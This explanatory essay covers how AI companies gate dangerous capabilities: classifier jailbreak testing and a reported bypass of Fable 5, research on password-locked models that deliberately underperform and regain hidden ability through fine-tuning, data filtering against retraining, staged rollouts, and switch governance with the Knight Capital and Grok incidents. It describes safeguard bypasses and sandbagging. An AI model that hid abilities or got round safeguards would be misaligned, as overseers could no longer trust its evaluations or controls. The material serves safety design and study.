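In the launch announcement, Anthropic cites over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing in which no one found a universal bypass. Nearly all of those hours went into the public competition, which targeted Opus 4.8. The classifier was the same one that protects Fable 5, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8, so the evidence for Fable 5 itself is thinner. Bounty participants also had no direct programmatic access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks.

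Even when testers attack the right target, a run of failures only puts an upper limit on the plausible success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p of about 3/n, the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible at 95 percent confidence. For the 2,000 failed submissions, that rate is 0.15 percent, so someone who could make 10,000 similar attempts might expect as many as 15 successes. The calculation also understates the risk, because real attackers learn from their failures and can share whatever works.

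The UK institute made the most progress on Fable 5 itself. Within hours its testers had a technique that drew out answers to single questions about attacks. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called the results interim and warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5 with other models. It was still working on the technique when Anthropic released the model.

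Anthropic had not promised more than this. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it says it aims to make any remaining bypass take so much time and resources that it can detect and stop the attacker before the technique spreads. For a classifier gate, then, "off" means that the ability is hard to reach, which is a much weaker guarantee than a shop gets from setting a feature toggle to "no".

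Safeguards have become harder to bypass across the industry. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best-protected models now require longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of request. According to Computer Weekly, the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal bypass in earlier generations of models and several hours in later ones, though they could get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

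### The Amazon report and the retrained classifier

Fable 5's gate had its first public failure within three days. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on June 12.

Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, could produce the one demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed only the classifiers' safety margin and had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-class models.

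This comparison is the right one for judging the damage, since an attacker gained little from work that the fallback model can also do. It is weaker evidence that the gate works. The classifiers should have stopped the request and didn't, and the comparison doesn't rule out that the same gap would have let through something harder. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and its account doesn't say how many tries the weaker models needed or how much they were told about where to look.

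Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It says the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, and repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If the rate were exactly 99 percent and each try were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. A gate also needs monitoring behind it, because a hundred flagged requests from one account should attract attention.

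### Testing again after every change

The new classifier changed the gate, so the June results no longer applied to the gate users faced in July. Later changes loosened it. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone could now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The same exception applied to Fable 5.1 in September. A tester who reused the old pass mark would have counted this permitted work as a failure of the gate.

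New weights can alter the gate even if the classifiers stay the same, because the probe depends on the main model's internal activity. Anthropic ran its automated attacker again for Fable 5.1, with revised tasks, a newer grading model and eight runs for each model. These changes meant the earlier 5 percent was no longer a fair comparison, so the company also repeated the test on Fable 5 and found the two about equally robust. Trajectory Labs spent another 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaks, but found no universal bypass and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

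### What retraining brings back

When a developer has suppressed a capability in a model's weights, testers need to check how much of it someone could recover by training the model further. This matters most when the weights are published or customers can fine-tune the model on their own data.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied this by locking models' abilities behind a password, so that each model imitated a much weaker one when the password was missing. One model could program at the level of a 7-billion-parameter model, but without the password it performed like one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

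For tasks with long written answers, such as programming, training on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one group of problems also improved performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could tell good answers from bad, training the model by rewarding its better attempts still often worked.

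A little training can reveal an ability that prompts miss, which helps a developer testing its own model. But the method was less reliable when the examples were poor, and the researchers warn that good ones may not exist for a model that surpasses the people who would write them. This problem has become more pressing since 2024. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so few people could write the examples for a test of its upper limit.

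Attempts to make suppression withstand retraining had little success at first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) could consistently undo the existing methods, and fewer were often enough. O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two suspicious biology terms, and in one version a small classifier then rechecked some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data and found that filtering caused no loss in unrelated abilities.

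The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as models protected by the older methods. Even harmless training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A firm that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore accidentally switch a suppressed ability back on.

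Whether 10,000 steps is enough is open to dispute. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be scarce, since the hazardous-biology questions and documents they borrowed, together with two companion sets, had cost over $200,000 to assemble. Those borrowed texts are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, and nobody has measured how the effort of building a truly dangerous collection relates to what a model would learn from it.

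Their work also shows that tests of whether a capability is off can easily mislead. On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A model with no relevant knowledge could therefore appear to have some of the capability. The researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

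Filtered models can also still use information that someone else supplies. They did well when given a passage containing the answer, and none of the defenses in the study held against every attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could make use of this by running a filtered model on its own servers and letting only trusted users connect it to a restricted library. An ordinary tool toggle would then control access to the dangerous knowledge, and vetted users would regain some of what filtering removed.

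### Chameleon

Meta's Chameleon is a published model with an ability switched off. Meta built it to read and write both text and images, but in June 2024 it published the weights for researchers in a form that accepted images and produced only text. Meta said that risks remained and that it was not releasing the image-generation model at that time.

The following month, academic researchers in Shanghai released Anole, a version of Chameleon that could produce images again after a small amount of further training. Anyone who had tested Meta's release in the intended way would have seen no images and could have concluded that the ability was gone, but the weights still held most of what was needed to produce them. Little harm was likely because many other image generators were already public, but Meta couldn't recall the downloaded copies. For published weights, the closed-gate test has to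 include retraining and take place before publication.

### Why the result ages

Evidence that a gate works can weaken even if the gate doesn't change. An ability that nobody could draw out of a model one year may be easy to draw out the next, even with identical weights. People find better prompts, build better tools around models and publish new ways past safeguards, and retraining gets cheaper. Attackers also get better AI systems to help them. For example, Anthropic built the automated attacker for its June tests around Opus 4.7, which newer models have since surpassed.

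The harm from a bypass can shrink over the same period. Anthropic's proposed severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, rates a bypass partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. In one hypothetical example, someone tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behavior scores 0. Developers could misapply this reasoning by assuming, without checking, that public tools have caught up with a gated ability.

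A test result is useful only when reported with its date, the exact configuration tested, and the methods and hours the testers had. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results on harmful requests a snapshot of early June 2026, and by July 1 the model had a different cyber classifier.

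## Widening access in stages

After testing a gate, a company still has to decide how fast to give users access. A rollout plan lists groups of users, called cohorts, in the order they get the new function. For each cohort, it sets out what staff will monitor, which results allow the company to move on and which require it to go back.

The shop might start by giving its new search to 1 percent of customers in New Zealand for a week. If they spend at least 99 percent as much as customers with the old search, the shop expands the new search to 10 percent. If searches fail twice as often as before, it turns the new search off for everyone. The shop should write these thresholds down before it starts, because by the second week somebody may have promised the feature to a supplier, which would make it easy to explain away a disappointing result.

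A plan for a dangerous capability needs different cohorts. Suppose a company wants to let the public use a model to look for vulnerabilities in software, while a gate still blocks the writing of exploits. With invented numbers, its plan might look like this:

| Who gets it | For how long | What staff watch | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vetted security teams | Four weeks | Useful findings, wrongly blocked requests, unusual logins | Staff have explained every unusual login | Anyone outside an approved team gets in |
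| Paid attackers using ordinary accounts | Four weeks | Ways past the gate | 500 hours of attacks produce no working exploit | One attack produces a working exploit |
| A random 1 percent of the public | Two weeks | Wrongly blocked requests, load, accounts flagged for misuse | Blocks affect fewer than 2 percent of harmless sessions | Staff confirm one case of serious misuse |
| Everyone | No end date | All of the above, plus reports from victims and police | | Staff confirm one case of serious misuse |

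By design, the company needs weeks of good results to move forward but must go back after a single bad case. It includes paid attackers because the other early cohorts can't show whether the gate will stop a determined criminal.

### What a clean canary can show

A canary release measures frequent events well. If safeguards trigger in 5 percent of sessions, the rate measured in a canary of 10,000 independent sessions will usually fall between 4.6 and 5.4 percent.

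Serious misuse should be far rarer, and a canary release may miss it completely. If n independent sessions pass without a harmful event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the same limit that applies to a run of failed attacks. For a clean canary of 1 million sessions, that is 3 harmful events per million sessions. At that rate, a full release with 100 million sessions a week would produce 300 harmful events a week.

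| True rate of harmful events | Chance that a canary of 1 million sessions contains at least one | Events a week at 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9 percent | 1,000 |
| 3 in 1 million | 95 percent | 300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63 percent | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 percent | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 percent | 1 |

If an event occurred once in 10 million sessions, about nine canaries in ten would show none, and the full release would then produce ten a week. Ten bad search results among 100 million would hardly matter, but ten successful attacks on hospitals would be a disaster. To bring the upper limit down to one event a week, the company would need 300 million clean sessions. A canary that large would involve as many sessions as three weeks of full release.

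The calculation also assumes that the company notices every harmful event. If it notices only one in ten, the upper limit rises to 30/n, or 3,000 events a week in the same example. The company could easily miss nine in ten, because the victim of a theft may never learn that the thief had help from a model.

Delayed harm makes this worse, because a two-week canary can't detect harm that takes two months to appear, however many sessions it includes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It then deletes the data in almost all cases. If an attack is discovered on day 60, the conversation behind it has probably been deleted. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible business customers can use the September model with no data retention until the company finishes a system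 that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.

### Why labs choose cohorts by trust

A random cohort works for shoppers but less well for attackers, who are few and act deliberately. Suppose 20 of a model's users are able and willing to carry out a serious attack with it. A random 1 percent of users would include none of them 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰), and the company would learn nothing about them. The other 18 percent of the time, the canary release would give the capability to at least one potential attacker. An attacker could also improve their odds of being included by opening hundreds of accounts.

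AI companies therefore start with people they have reason to trust, which lowers the danger during that stage. But if 200 vetted organizations use a model for two months without attacking anybody, the company has some evidence that its vetting works and almost none about what the public would do. Evidence for the next stage has to come mainly from people who deliberately try to get past the gate.

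Trusted users can also lose control of their accounts. A criminal who steals a password from a vetted security firm gets the same access as the firm, so companies check an applicant's security as well as its intentions.

### From 50 partners to the public

Anthropic's Mythos-class models have gone through more stages of access than most models. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 members. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company then added about 150 more, all of which had to meet its security criteria. By then, partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic planned to favor providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers in later expansions.

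When Anthropic announced that expansion in early June, it wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered robust enough. Its condition in April had been that safeguards be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", in the words of the Anthropic launch announcement. Outsiders can't check whether safeguards meet that condition. A numerical threshold, such as how many hours the safeguards must withstand expert attackers, would have let them see whether the company had met its condition or changed what it required.

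Everyone could use Fable 5 on the first day, rather than 1 percent of users first. Anthropic staged access for subscribers to manage demand, much as Facebook staged Chat. Subscribers were to have the model at no extra cost until June 22, then pay for usage until the company had enough computing capacity. For safety, Anthropic staged the range of subjects. The public had the whole model behind classifiers that covered most of biology and cyberattack, and in later steps the company either moved a classifier's boundary or let another vetted group past it.

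### The August change to biology

The first large step came on August 7, after both models had returned from a suspension in June. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months, including the great majority who never ask about biology. The block also affected people with ordinary questions. Constantin quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

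To block fewer harmless requests, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Fable 5 could then interpret lab results, explain symptoms and help health professionals with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

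In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. A month later, Anthropic narrowed the claim, saying the safeguards fired 85 percent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two claims could imply very different totals. If, for example, 1,000 fallbacks used to include 700 everyday questions and 300 from professional researchers, cutting all fallbacks by 85 percent would leave 150. Cutting only the everyday ones by 85 percent would leave 405, including all 300 from researchers.

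Neither figure measures the share of dangerous requests that the new boundary lets through. A plan for widening this gate needs that number as well as the share of harmless requests the gate blocks. Anthropic says only that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research. Publishing an exact miss rate might help attackers a little, but without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 percent came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser rule.

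### Vulnerabilities, exploits and vetted users

Access to cybersecurity capabilities widened in two ways. One was to let people see the model's results without using the model directly, as Claude Security does. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on August 21 that Claude Security's scans would run on Mythos 5, and that the company was working with security firms to build the model into their tools.

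The other path widened what the public could do. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, could look for vulnerabilities in source code but not develop exploits for them. It sent requests for penetration testing (authorized attacks on a client's systems) and for scanning finished programs for flaws to a weaker model. Anthropic reports about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of that drop came from allowing previously blocked work, so it doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. The company should recalculate the earlier intervention rate under the new rules before it uses the comparison to justify widening access again.

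Vetted users came next. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its biology program by late August, in partnership with the US government. At first only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Then, on October 6, the company opened Mythos-class models to security professionals at three levels, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced. The help page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

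| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower |
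| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, with the US government involved in the review | 25 | None |

Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden at every level. An organization that applies for a higher level but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic finishes the review. In six months, direct access to a Mythos-class model had widened from about 50 organizations to any independent researcher who could pass an identity check and convince Anthropic that the work was defensive.

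Restrictions on public access also kept loosening. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

### OpenAI's vetted access and the preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also sorts users by trust. According to Claw Times, its Trusted Access for Cyber program had three levels by the time of GPT-5.5. The public got the model with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards for work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. A few defenders of critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to be more permissive. A separately trained variant gives the developer another model to test and protect, which Anthropic's shared weights avoid.

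GPT-5.6 went through a stage that OpenAI hadn't planned. In June 2026 the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On June 26 OpenAI gave all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies and said it hoped to release them broadly within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said more mildly that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

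A preview of that size would be nearly worthless as a test for misuse. Even if none of 20 randomly chosen companies misused a model, the plausible rate of misuse among companies could still be as high as 14 percent, and these 20 were not chosen at random. The preview was probably meant to give the administration time to build its framework for testing new models. OpenAI cooperated, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes its objection that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders, and shouldn't become the long-term default.

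OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. Anyone could download the weights released at each stage, so OpenAI could delay the next version but could not withdraw the ones already out. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and its release is mainly of interest as an early attempt to look for misuse between stages.

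### What the stages buy

The best argument for staged access is that use reveals problems that tests miss. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cyber classifiers within three days of the public launch, despite months of preparation by Anthropic and its testers. Complaints from biologists and patients are also hard to simulate. If a company learns of these problems while the dangerous subjects are still mostly closed, it can fix them before they matter much.

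Stages also give defenders time. Anthropic describes Glasswing as a window in which its partners could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Axios reports that, in a test, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. Organizations that take weeks to install a patch would be exposed for nearly all of that time to anyone with a comparable model.

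The window's benefit is uncertain. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. Finding flaws had become easy, but they still had to be verified. Finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs the software and they install the repair. A company that justifies a restricted stage as giving defenders time should therefore count repairs, and could widen access once a certain share is complete.

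### Objections to going slowly

Staged access can fairly be criticized for teaching little about the most serious harms. Rare failures are unlikely to appear among a small group of users, and the history of Fable 5 also supports the criticism. Glasswing partners used a model with the cyber safeguards lifted, so two months of their work couldn't show whether the classifiers on the public version could be bypassed. The Amazon bypass became known only after everyone had access. A better plan would give hostile testers more time to attack the real safeguards before public release. They wouldn't find every rare failure, but a direct search would replace some of the waiting for failures to appear. The quieter stages would still be useful for measuring false alarms and load.

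Waiting also hurts defenders who aren't in the first cohort. During the June suspension, about 100 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to restore Fable 5. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, summarizes their case as a warning that the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. They were objecting to a complete withdrawal, but the same reasoning applies to any stage that keeps most defenders out. Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers can get something comparable elsewhere. The company running the rollout doesn't control when that happens, so a small hospital that has to wait two years for access may get it long after attackers have a comparable model.

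Vetting may also favor incumbents. A company's own testing team that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access must show, among other things, an established security program. It can do this with a recognized certificate, the security section of its annual report or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A small testing firm without an industry credential must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and produce a recent report or client reference. Large firms already have most of this evidence. Individuals can't apply for this level at all, even if they are more skilled than the firms that can.

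Anthropic reduces the disadvantage to newcomers in defensive work by opening the lowest access level to individuals and aiming to decide on applications within two days. In the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved under an earlier version of the program that afternoon. The disadvantage is greater in exploit development and biology, where a new company may have to compete for months against rivals that already have the better model. Some of this unfairness is hard to avoid because a track record is one of the few ways to tell whether an unfamiliar applicant is honest. A developer can reduce it by accepting several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic does, and by publishing how many applicants of each size it turns away.

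The objection that gradual exposure makes people used to risk is harder to answer, because each step looks modest beside the one before it. Anthropic reported about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions in its coding tool with Fable 5.1, and then 55 percent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2. The two figures cover different things, but if both applied to the same traffic, the safeguards would stop only 18 percent of what they originally did (0.40 × 0.45). A proposal to remove 82 percent of the blocks at once would have drawn far more scrutiny than either change did. The drift is easiest to miss when a company adjusts only a classifier, since that may not count as a release.

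Fewer blocks can also mean that the gate has become more accurate, and Anthropic hasn't only loosened its safeguards. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than it would otherwise have needed, because the model was better at cyberattack than its predecessor. A fixed baseline would make it possible to distinguish better accuracy from a drift toward looser standards. The company could keep one set of dangerous requests from the first launch, run it against every later version of the gate, and report the share that gets through each time alongside the fall in false alarms. It would have to add new attacks and score them separately, so that changes to the test didn't obscure a rising miss rate on the old set.

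## Controlling who can change a switch

Staged access only works if nobody can skip a stage, and a feature toggle makes skipping easy. When the shop's engineers rewrite the search code, a colleague reads the change, automated tests run and somebody deploys a new version. But a product manager may only have to edit a number in a web form to raise the share of customers who get the new search from 1 percent to 100, possibly without anyone else checking the change first.

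Companies can put changed settings through the same review as changed code, as Facebook's 2015 paper on its configuration system describes. But they adopt toggles largely to avoid the slow process for changing code, and setting a flag to "yes" rarely looks as risky as installing a new program. In 2012 one firm lost more than $460 million because a flag still had its old meaning on a single server.

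### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. This account of its accident comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator.

Knight had a program that took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. One old function, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a flag could still start it. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

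In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It reused the Power Peg flag to turn the new code on, intending to delete Power Peg at the same time. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. The same flag now did two different things. In simplified form:

```
# Seven servers, with the new code
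if order.flag is yes:
    handle the order under the new program

# The eighth server, with the old code
if order.flag is yes:
    repeat:
        send a small order to an exchange
    # the count that used to end this loop is elsewhere
```

The exchange's program opened on August 1, and orders with the flag began to arrive. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Over roughly 45 minutes, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million a minute. Other investors were also affected. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

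From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled", before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, the technology team made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, so flagged orders started Power Peg on those servers too.

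The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a "simple double-check" could have averted the accident. That seems right, provided the second technician had checked all eight servers, because someone asked only to approve the flag's new value would have seen nothing wrong with it.

Staging the installation didn't help either. The new code went out over several days, but the orders that would use it didn't come until August 1, so the early stages tested very little. A company that installs a dangerous function in stages still has to activate it in stages.

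Knight also reviewed its risk controls periodically, but those reviews never considered unused code on the servers, so they missed Power Peg, which had been dormant for nine years. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Flags that nobody removes

Old flags are common. Tërnava went through more than 4,000 additions and removals of toggles in the histories of Kubernetes and GitLab:

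| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Toggles added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Toggles removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Added per month | 5.85 | 55.52 |
| Removed per month | 4.35 | 49.00 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Longest life of any removed toggle | 2,305 days | 1,696 days |
| Active toggles that have outlived that record | 8 | 25 |

Kubernetes added about 35 percent more toggles than it removed, and GitLab added about 13 percent more. The Kubernetes figure is probably too low, because its engineers renamed or re-sorted toggles in bulk three times, and each of those toggles is counted as both removed and added. Without those roughly 210 cases, additions would exceed removals by about 65 percent. The growth in the number of active toggles is unaffected, since the extra additions and removals cancel out.

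Toggle lifespans in the two projects are more similar when measured in releases. Kubernetes releases a new version roughly every quarter and GitLab every month, and the typical toggle in both lasts about six versions. Tërnava treats the 33 toggles that have outlived the record as permanent in practice, although their developers meant them to be temporary. Those records are still shorter than Power Peg's nine years.

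Clean-up can be partly automated. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams, 2022) describes a tool at Uber that finds an unused toggle's code, prepares a change that deletes it, and sends the change to the developer who created the toggle. In a year and a half it did this for 1,381 toggles, and developers accepted 65 percent of the changes without edits. The other 480 or so still needed a person's work or judgment, which is a good reason not to let such a tool delete code unsupervised.

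An AI company could use something similar to clear out old tools and prompts. But the leftovers around a gated model are more likely to be permissions, such as an account cleared for a project that has ended or a test setting that skips a classifier. An attacker who found one of these permissions could use it instead of a jailbreak.

### Two changes to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. It misbehaved badly twice in 2025 after changes to its instructions, and xAI published an explanation each time.

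The first statement, posted on May 15, concerned a change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before. Someone had told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok had begun raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI called the change unauthorized. Whoever made it had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

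In February, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had acknowledged an earlier change of this kind, in which an employee altered Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. The employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

xAI's account of the July failure doesn't mention any rule-breaking. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions to what Grok received. Among other things, they told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. The update was active for 16 hours, during which Grok repeated extremist views and praised Hitler. xAI then deleted the old code and restructured the system. It stressed that the fault was independent of the language model underneath.

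Much as with Power Peg, an old function came back because nobody had deleted it. The incident also exposed a limit of the remedy xAI had adopted in May. The public could read Grok's prompt by July, and the published file showed one edit from that week, a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. But the instructions that xAI blamed apparently came in by another route. A public log would catch that kind of change only if it recorded the complete text that reaches the model after all the upstream code has run. Outsiders also have only xAI's account of which instructions did the damage.

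### A record for every dangerous switch

Most of these failures have fairly cheap remedies. A company can begin by requiring a written record for each switch that controls a dangerous capability. With invented details, one might look like this:

```
name:         exploit_writing_for_vetted_teams
effect:       cyber classifier ignores accounts on the vetted list
safe state:   classifier screens every account
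owner:        head of cyber access (now J. Osei)
expires:      March 1, 2027, then returns to the safe state
to widen:     two approvals, one from outside the product team
to narrow:    any engineer on call
spreads to:   test accounts, then 1 server, then 5 percent, then all
alarm if:     an account not on the vetted list gets through
```

Toggles with an owner tend to be removed sooner, according to research reviewed by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues. Each toggle's record should name a job as well as a person, because people leave. Kubernetes developers write an owner and sometimes a removal version in comments beside a toggle's definition, but people can ignore comments. Hodgson describes a stricter method, in which a test fails, or the program won't even start, once a toggle has passed its expiry date. Preventing startup would be a bad idea for a safeguard that has to keep running. It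 is safer to let the permission expire and block access to the capability, even if a vetted customer is locked out over a weekend. Teams also shouldn't give an old flag a new meaning, as Knight did.

Some practitioners require a team to remove one toggle before adding another. This rule would suit temporary toggles better than it would suit permissions for vetted users.

The May incident at xAI shows why a written policy isn't enough. Servers should reject a changed setting unless two people have signed it. The second signer should see the effect of the change in plain terms, such as "3,100 more accounts will be able to write exploits", because "percent: 10" is easy to approve without thinking about what it does.

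The rule for who can change a switch has to depend on what the change does. Turning off a shop's search feature is the cautious choice, but turning off a safety classifier lets through requests it would have blocked. If a company let any engineer turn anything off in an emergency, any engineer could remove a model's safeguards.

**A log that insiders can't rewrite.** Every change should leave an entry with the time, the old and new settings, the reason and the names of those who approved it. An ordinary log is little protection against an employee who can edit it. One established solution is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous fingerprint:

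fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1),

where H is a function that gives a completely different result if even one character of its input changes. Someone who altered an entry from last month would then change every fingerprint after it. The company can publish the latest fingerprint daily and give the entries themselves to an outside auditor. This lets the auditor detect tampering without telling attackers where a classifier's threshold lies. It doesn't reveal a change that the system never logged, so the servers should accept settings only from the log.

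In a staged rollout, the function has to be in use at each step listed in the record, or the test will be as uninformative as Knight's was. Testers can use accounts of each type to send requests that should pass and requests that should fail.

**Alarms on unexpected activation.** The SEC criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its program with those that had entered it. An AI company can make the same kind of comparison:

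```
cleared = accounts on the vetting team's own list
served  = accounts that got answers with the classifier bypassed

if served includes any account not in cleared:
    close the gate and call the person on duty
```

The two lists must come from different sources. If both come from the flag's setting, they will always agree, even when the setting is wrong. An automated test account without clearance can also send a forbidden request every minute, so a gate left open by mistake should trigger the alarm within about a minute.

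An alarm is useless if it goes to people who don't read it. In September 2026 guidelines for training its most advanced models, OpenAI suggested that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). That rule would have stopped Knight's program before the market opened if someone had first classed the 97 emails as high priority.

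### OpenAI's reviews between stages

A company also opens a gate when it moves a whole model to a new group of users. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that before each move a model must pass a safety review covering both the model and its safeguards.

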